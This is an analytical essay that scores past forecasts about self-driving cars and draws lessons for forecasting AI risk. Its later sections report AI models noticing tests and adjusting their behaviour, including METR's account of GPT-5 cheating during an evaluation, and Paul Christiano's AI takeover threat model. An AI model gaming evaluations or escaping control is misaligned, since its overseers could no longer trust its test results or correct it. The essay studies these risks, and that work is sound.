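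Common-mode failures, in which one fault stops many cars at once, are also hard to see in averages. Suppose that 1,000 cars run day and night, and that each stalls for an hour once in every 1,000 hours. On average, one car is stuck at any moment, which comes to 8,760 stalled hours a year. If a network fault then stops 100 cars for two hours, the total rises by 200 hours, or only 2.3%. Yet a city that can easily cope with one stuck car at a time may have its main roads closed by a hundred at once, perhaps during the same emergency that caused the fault.

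Regulators could measure these disruptions directly by having companies report how long their cars block a lane, how many cars a single fault has stopped, and how often they delay an emergency vehicle. These figures would supplement the injury rate, which covers far more of the harm that cars do. Waymo's cars have probably prevented hundreds of injuries, and there is no evidence that blocking streets or passing school buses has caused nearly as many.

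### Who saw them coming

"Nobody predicted it" is true of less of this than it may seem.

| Failure | Warning around 2015 | Warning signs before the latest incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading people who direct traffic | Yes, from Sivak and Schoettle and from Cummings | Years of testing |
| Flooded roads | Yes, from the same people | Years of testing |
| Entering work zones | Partly: Sivak and Schoettle named construction crews directing traffic | The incidents of April and May 2026 |
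| Driving past stopped school buses | No prominent one | Citations from September 2025 |
| Many cars stopping at once by accident | Hardly any | Cruise's stalls of 2022 and 2023 |

In their January 2015 white paper, Sivak and Schoettle listed flooded roads and police officers or construction crews directing traffic among the situations that would be difficult for self-driving cars. A year later in the Senate, Cummings also named standing water and a police officer's hand signals. Waymo recalled its cars over both problems in 2026. These predictions about what would be hard for a machine held true for more than a decade.

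The companies did not ignore these dangers, however. Waymo's cars can follow hand signals much of the time, and the November recall concerned a car that followed an officer's signals and then lost sight of the officer. Forecasters had described cars that could not handle such situations at all. The cars now on the road usually do, but the fleet is large enough that failures happen every few weeks.

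The school bus fault would have been much harder to foresee. Someone in 2015 could have guessed that cars would sometimes fail to detect a stop arm, but these cars detected it, stopped, and then left because of a rule intended to make them drive considerately. Waymo might still have caught the fault by testing each new version of its software against parked school buses and continuing each test after the car had stopped.

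Stalled fleets are the strongest example of a gap in the forecasts. People worried about hackers stopping many cars at once, but few discussed the same thing happening by accident. The risk was easy to overlook in 2015, when there were only a few dozen test cars and each had a safety operator who could drive a stuck car out of the way. But foreseeing it required no knowledge of self-driving software. Phone networks and power grids already failed from time to time, and anyone who knew that a fleet would depend on them could have asked what the cars would do during an outage.

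Warnings about stalled cars had begun by May 2022, when someone who claimed to work at Cruise wrote anonymously to the Public Utilities Commission that the company regularly lost contact with its cars, which then blocked traffic. San Francisco's transport and fire officials repeatedly objected, with lists of incidents, before the commission voted in August 2023. The commission considered the warnings but decided they did not justify a delay. That decision was defensible with regard to crashes, since there was little evidence that the cars injured people more often than human drivers did. But it left the companies to deal with the stalls, and ten cars stopped in North Beach the day after the vote.

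People had therefore warned in time of the dangers seen in the 2025 power cut and the Wuhan outage. Waymo had seen its main competitor's cars stall in the same city because they could not reach remote staff. More than two years later, during the power cut, Waymo's own cars waited at dark traffic lights for answers from remote staff.

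## What the cases share, and what carries over to forecasts of AI risk

In 2015, people paid little attention to some of the failures now seen on the road in 2026, and a lot of attention to other dangers that never happened. The table scores twelve predictions from 2014 to 2016 on whether the event happened, by which mechanism, how often and when.

| Prediction | Source type | Did it happen? | As described? | How often? | When? |
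|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People supervising a car stop paying attention | Expert | Yes | Yes | No rate given; 13 fatal frontal crashes in one NHTSA review | No date given; within months |
| Cars mishandle floods and hand signals | Expert | Yes | Mostly | No rate given; rare per car, regular across a fleet | No date given; recalls in 2026 |
| Cars lack an experienced driver's anticipation | Expert | Yes, in Tempe | Yes | No rate given; little sign of it at Waymo | No date given; 2018 |
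| Safety worsens in mixed traffic | Expert | No sign yet | – | People hit Waymos from behind no more often than other cars | Could last decades |
| Hackers crash cars | Expert and official | No confirmed case | Only in demonstrations | None confirmed in eleven years | No date given |
| Driverless cars become weapons | Official | No known case | – | Few cars that could test it | Right about when the cars would arrive |
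| Automation threatens 2.2 to 3.1 million jobs | Official | Too early to tell | – | Driverless trucks do a tiny share of the work | No date given |
| Driverless cars reach the mass market | Industry | No | Robotaxis came instead | Under a twentieth of the rides Lyft planned | Mostly due by 2021; missed |
| Removing human drivers prevents most crashes | Industry | Partly | Partly | 82% fewer injury crashes at Waymo; deaths unsettled | Mostly undated |
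| Nearly 6 million driving jobs disappear | Press | No | – | The number of truck drivers rose | Due 2025 to 2030 |
| Carmakers must first solve the trolley dilemma | Press | No | – | No known case on the road | Driverless service opened in 2020 anyway |
| A fatal crash dooms the industry | Press | No | Fear rose, then fell | Uber left; most others resumed | The crash came in 2018 |

The experts did best. Three of their five predictions came true roughly as described, and none of the three from the press did. Industry was right that driverless cars could prevent many crashes, but badly wrong about when most people would be riding in them. Officials are hard to score because two of their three predictions have barely been tested.

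This is weak evidence for trusting experts over journalists. If the three hits had been spread at random among those eight predictions, all three would have gone to experts about 18% of the time. The sample is also hand-picked, so other documents could change the count, and the labels "expert" and "journalist" are imprecise. For example, the fear of a doomed industry that Nextgov reported came from engineers it had interviewed.

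The groups also made different kinds of predictions. A researcher who says that people lose concentration, without saying when or how often, is much harder to prove wrong than an executive who promises mass production by 2021. The evidence behind a claim also seems to matter more than the job of the person making it. Chris Urmson was right about inattentive drivers, where he had Google's footage of its own employees, but he relied on the misread 94% figure when he talked about preventing crashes.

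### Lessons, with exceptions

The warning about inattentive drivers rested on decades of experiments as well as Google's films. The forecasts about hackers and programmed sacrifices rested on much less evidence about what people would actually do. But evidence about human behaviour did not always beat vivid scenarios. Bonnefon and colleagues asked people about a product that nobody could buy, and AAA's surveys of fear did not predict Waymo's growth. One of Cummings's most vivid images, the driver who climbs into the back seat, came true. The useful evidence came from watching people use the real thing. For AI, that favours studies of people working with current systems over polls about future ones.

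The Jeep hack proved that an attack was possible, but eleven years later there is still no confirmed crash caused by a malicious hack. A test showing that an AI model can help a novice make a biological weapon is similar evidence. It matters a great deal, but it doesn't show how many people want such a weapon or what else they would need. Attacks did follow where they were profitable, as car thieves soon exploited the kind of weakness that the researchers had demonstrated. A forecaster should therefore ask who gains from an attack as well as who could carry one out.

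Warnings can also prevent what they predict, as the Jeep recall may have done, but often they don't. San Francisco's officials complained about stalled robotaxis for more than a year, and the stalls continued. Forecasters can avoid arguments about whether a warning prevented the harm by giving two estimates in advance, one assuming people act on the warning and one assuming they don't.

Waymo's record shows that average safety can improve while new kinds of failure appear. Similarly, an AI system that makes fewer mistakes than the clerks it replaces could make the same mistake in every office at once. The possibility of new failures isn't always a reason to delay release. According to Semafor, a 2017 RAND report found that releasing self-driving cars once they are slightly safer than human drivers, rather than waiting until they are much safer, could prevent hundreds of thousands of deaths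 over three decades. But that calculation depends on the new failures staying small enough to learn from.

Company conduct also affects the risk. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute paper by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares Waymo, Cruise, Tesla and Uber and argues that the companies with better safety practices did better in the market because of those practices. That is plausible for Cruise, but Uber's technology was already behind its rivals', Tesla is still in business, and four companies are too few to settle the question. If carelessness did set these companies back, it did so only after someone had been hurt.

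Outsiders depend on AI companies for evidence, much as regulators depended on Cruise. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Anthropic was still far more open than Cruise, because METR had the right to say that the redactions existed and whether its conclusions depended on them. But readers still have to take those conclusions largely on trust.

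### Splitting a forecast into parts

A forecaster can apply most of these lessons by splitting a prediction into factors and estimating each one. For example, a forecaster might want to predict how much damage AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) will do next year by deleting or corrupting company data. The numbers in this example are invented.

- **Exposure:** agents carry out 2 billion tasks on live company systems.
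- **Chance of failure per use:** one task in a million destroys something important.
- **Severity:** the average failure costs $50,000 if nothing stops it.
- **Countermeasures:** backups and human approval prevent 80% of the failures from doing harm, so 20% get through.

Expected damage = 2,000,000,000 × 0.000001 × $50,000 × 0.2 = $20 million

The next table changes one factor at a time.

| Change | Failures that get through | Expected damage |
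|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | $20 million |
| Ten times as many tasks | 4,000 | $200 million |
| Half the failure rate | 200 | $10 million |
| Countermeasures stop 98% | 40 | $2 million |
| One failure in 10,000 costs $5 billion | 400 | $220 million |

Raising the countermeasures' effectiveness from 80% to 98% cuts the damage by 90%, because the share that gets through falls from 20% to 2%. A forecaster who leaves out countermeasures would predict $100 million in damage, five times the $20 million expected at 80% effectiveness.

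In the last row, the rare disaster accounts for about 90% of the expected damage. But if 400 failures get through in a year, there is a 96% chance that none of them causes the $5 billion disaster, and the damage in a year without it would be about $20 million. A forecast based on a few ordinary years would therefore miss most of the expected damage. The same problem arises with an attack on a whole fleet of cars.

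The factors also affect each other. If agents become ten times as common because they nearly always work, people may stop checking them, as Tesla's drivers did. If the countermeasures then stop only 50% of failures instead of 80%, the damage rises to $500 million, 25 times the original estimate rather than ten times.

Forecasting the number of tasks separately from the danger of each task makes the forecast easier to learn from afterwards. If the damage comes to $200 million, the forecaster can check whether there were more tasks than expected or whether each task was more dangerous, since those errors call for different corrections. Adding probabilities also helps, because a forecast such as "a 70% chance of more than 1 billion tasks" can be given a Brier score at the end of the year, unlike a vague one such as "agents will be widely used."

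### How AI forecasters have scored

Unlike the car forecasters of 2015, some AI forecasters have given probabilities and had them scored. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Some were experts on particular dangers, and others were "superforecasters", who had a good record of short-term predictions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

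The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. Four of these concerned AI progress, and both groups had thought the actual results unlikely.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
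| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Scored as four yes-or-no forecasts, these give the superforecasters a Brier score of about 0.82 and the experts about 0.58. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. However, all four results depended on how fast language models improved, so they count as far fewer than four separate mistakes.

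The tournament's forecasters didn't underestimate technology in every field, since the same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, assuming nothing would change and extending the existing trend. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat extending the trend.

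The most important result for AI risk is that the forecasters who were accurate on the short-run questions did not agree about the long run. The correlations between people's scores on those questions and their estimates of existential risk were all close to zero. Predicting test scores well may be a different skill from judging whether humanity will survive, or 38 questions may be too few to reveal a connection. Either way, comparing forecasters' records cannot yet settle the argument about catastrophe.

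A later survey asked 421 people to forecast AI in 2025. They were a very different group, mostly early in their careers, and three quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance that highly capable AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, their median forecasts look good on some tests of AI ability. They expected a score of 40% on a set of very hard maths problems, for example, and the result was 40.7%. They did worse on events in the wider world:

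- They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion. It reached $30.4 billion.
- They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem. About 0.6% did.
- They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high". It did.

They also gave 60% and 65% to similar increases for cyberattacks and for models acting autonomously, both of which happened. The Brier score for the three forecasts is 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% each time. Even these questions measured OpenAI's opinion of what its models could do, so the results provide very little evidence of how well anyone can forecast actual harm.

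Ajeya Cotra, who came third in that survey, later showed how hard it is to correct a forecast. METR measures AI models by their "time horizon", which is how long humans take to do the tasks that a model completes about half the time. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours on software tasks by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. In March, after a new model had reached about 12 hours, she called that prediction much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) and guessed more than 100 hours instead.

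In November METR, where Cotra now works, reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). That is close to the January forecast. The comparison is rough because METR was using new and harder tasks by then, but the original forecast may have been better than the correction.

Experts and superforecasters in another panel also raised their expectations of AI's impact between summer 2025 and spring 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). New evidence should change people's minds, so one upward revision is no sign of a mistake. But people who revise upwards every year should probably have started higher.

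Executives promised driverless cars years too early, while AI forecasters have often expected progress to come later than it did. "New technology always takes longer than people say" is therefore a poor rule to carry over to AI. It fits companies predicting their own products much better than it fits independent forecasters predicting AI test scores.

### The case for learning from cars

In a 2023 IEEE Spectrum article, Mary Cummings drew five lessons for AI from self-driving cars. Human error doesn't disappear when software replaces the driver, because programmers make mistakes too. AI fails in ways that are hard to predict, such as "phantom braking", in which a car brakes hard for no visible reason. NHTSA had received 758 complaints about it from owners of two Tesla models by May 2022. Cummings also argued that statistical guesses are no substitute for judgment, that AI needs constant maintenance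 as the world changes, and that companies must consider its effects on the systems around it.

The last two lessons have held up very well. Wuhan's blocked roads were an effect on the surrounding system, and Waymo's school bus fault supports the lesson about maintenance, although a routine software change caused that fault. The lesson about programmers' errors is true but incomplete. Waymo's software has its own faults, but its cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, so the new errors haven't cancelled out the benefit of removing drivers' errors.

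Cummings's claim about judgment has held up worst. She wrote that language models had no real knowledge, and called people who said machines could outsmart humans "Chicken Littles". By November 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. Her practical advice, such as not leaving companies to police themselves, doesn't depend on that claim.

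Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars to argue that AI will change the world slowly. A computer learned to play superb chess in hours by playing against itself, since losing a practice game harms no one. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle, in which better software allowed more driving, which produced more data for improving the software. But that took more than two decades, because safety limited how much each round could attempt. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other high-stakes uses of AI to develop slowly for the same reason.

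The slow pace is also their main reason for doubting that AI will get out of control. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of something important. Robotaxis broadly fit this description. California took Cruise's cars off the road after one dragged a woman 20 feet, and barred Waymo's from freeways before they had hurt anyone in a closed lane.

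Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that not every industry works like this. When a car hits somebody, it is usually clear which company built it. Social media companies have faced much weaker pressure because it is hard to prove that an algorithm caused a particular harm. Some uses of AI will resemble social media more than cars.

### Where the comparison may fail

AI is probably spreading faster than driverless cars did. Waymo's fleet grew about 13-fold in six years, while the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew nearly fivefold in 2025. A robotaxi company has to buy each car and map each city, but an AI company can give a new model to all its customers in a day.

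People can have access to a tool without relying on it, though. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. A forecast of AI's harms should therefore consider how much people use it and for what, not only how many people use it.

The underlying technology has progressed quickly. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold a year. The exact horizons are uncertain, though. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time barely changed under different assumptions, but that the horizons themselves could be more than twice as long or less than half as long. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that at a stricter standard of 80% success,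 horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

Trends can also change. AI companies track how well their models predict text outside their training data, and OpenAI published its results for 13 models in November 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the prediction error had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous few years. Extending past trends was hard to beat in the 2022 tournament, but anyone who extended this one in January 2026 would have been badly wrong.

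One possible cause is that AI now helps to build AI, whereas cars never helped to design better cars. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI research by AI probably explained most of the increase. Narayanan (2026) allows for this in *What will be left for us to work on?*, where the comparison with ordinary technology holds "unless and until" there is a break such as AI improving itself. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that even if AI's effects were gradual at first, that wouldn't show that AI is continuous with past technologies. This is logically right, though a gradual start would at least give people time to react.

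AI also lacks a good equivalent of miles driven. A mile on a city street and a mile on a freeway carry different risks, but researchers can separate them and compare each with human drivers. One "use" of AI might be a question about spelling or a day's unsupervised work on a bank's software. AI has no equivalent of the police crash report either, so most failures leave no public record. Reporting rules could partly fix this. NHTSA had no reliable count of driver-assistance crashes until it required companies to report them, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend similar reporting of harm from AI.

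The problem of systems that game their tests would be harder to fix. There is no reason to expect Waymo's car to drive better when a regulator is watching. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), the researcher Paul Christiano says that AI systems can notice that they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes many cases of OpenAI's GPT-5 cheating during an evaluation, though METR thought it unlikely that the model was deliberately hiding its abilities.

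Volkswagen also cheated on tests of its diesels, but its engineers did so on purpose, whereas an AI model might learn to cheat without its developers' knowledge. If a system behaves well only during tests, the rule of three is useless, because even a million safe tests are no evidence of how it will behave afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this is an engineering problem, since developers can inspect a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to detect the cheating. They may be right, but these methods would have to improve as fast as the models do.

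### Christiano's warning

The most serious difference is that an AI failure might be impossible to reverse. Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, opened a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He meant that AI systems would control what happens on Earth, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*).

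A week later, in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), Christiano said the risk over the next year is "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if companies race ahead without precautions. He was speaking for himself, not the board. He wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, and acknowledges that few people share his view.

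This is a very good forecast by the standards of 2015. It includes a mechanism, a probability, a deadline and an account of how the risk depends on what companies do. Christiano also has relevant expertise. But the record of driverless cars can't show whether 10% is too high, because none of the twelve predictions in the table concerned people losing control of a technology altogether. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that such numbers "lack meaningful epistemic foundations", because there is no set of similar past events or precise model to calculate them from.

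They would rather choose policies that help whichever view is right, such as stronger cybersecurity and better incident reporting. That is sensible, but they acknowledge that some policies help if one view is right and do harm if the other is. Releasing powerful models for anyone to use, for example, prevents a few companies from holding all the power, but would make a dangerous system much harder to contain. Governments can't decide on such policies without some estimate of how likely an AI takeover is, even if nobody puts a number on it.

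The two sides disagree most about where the danger would begin. Narayanan and Kapoor think that risks come mainly from how people deploy AI, so a gradual rollout would reveal problems while they were still small. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano argues that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could become too capable for people to control. If he is right, an AI system could become dangerous before its developers released it, unlike a car, which can't hit anyone until it is on the road. The kind of gradual rollout that made robotaxis safer would then start too late.

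Waiting won't quickly settle how high the risk is. Suppose someone thinks the risk of an AI takeover in the next year is equally likely to be 10% or 1%. If the year passes without one, the probability that the higher figure was right falls only from 50% to 48%. And if a takeover did happen, there might be nobody left who could learn from it.

Christiano's other forecast is easier to check. He sees about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if the industry doesn't slow down. By superintelligence, he means AI powerful enough to overthrow a government. Someone who initially thought his estimate and a 1% estimate were equally likely to be right should put the chance that his is right at 40% if no superintelligence has appeared by November 2027.
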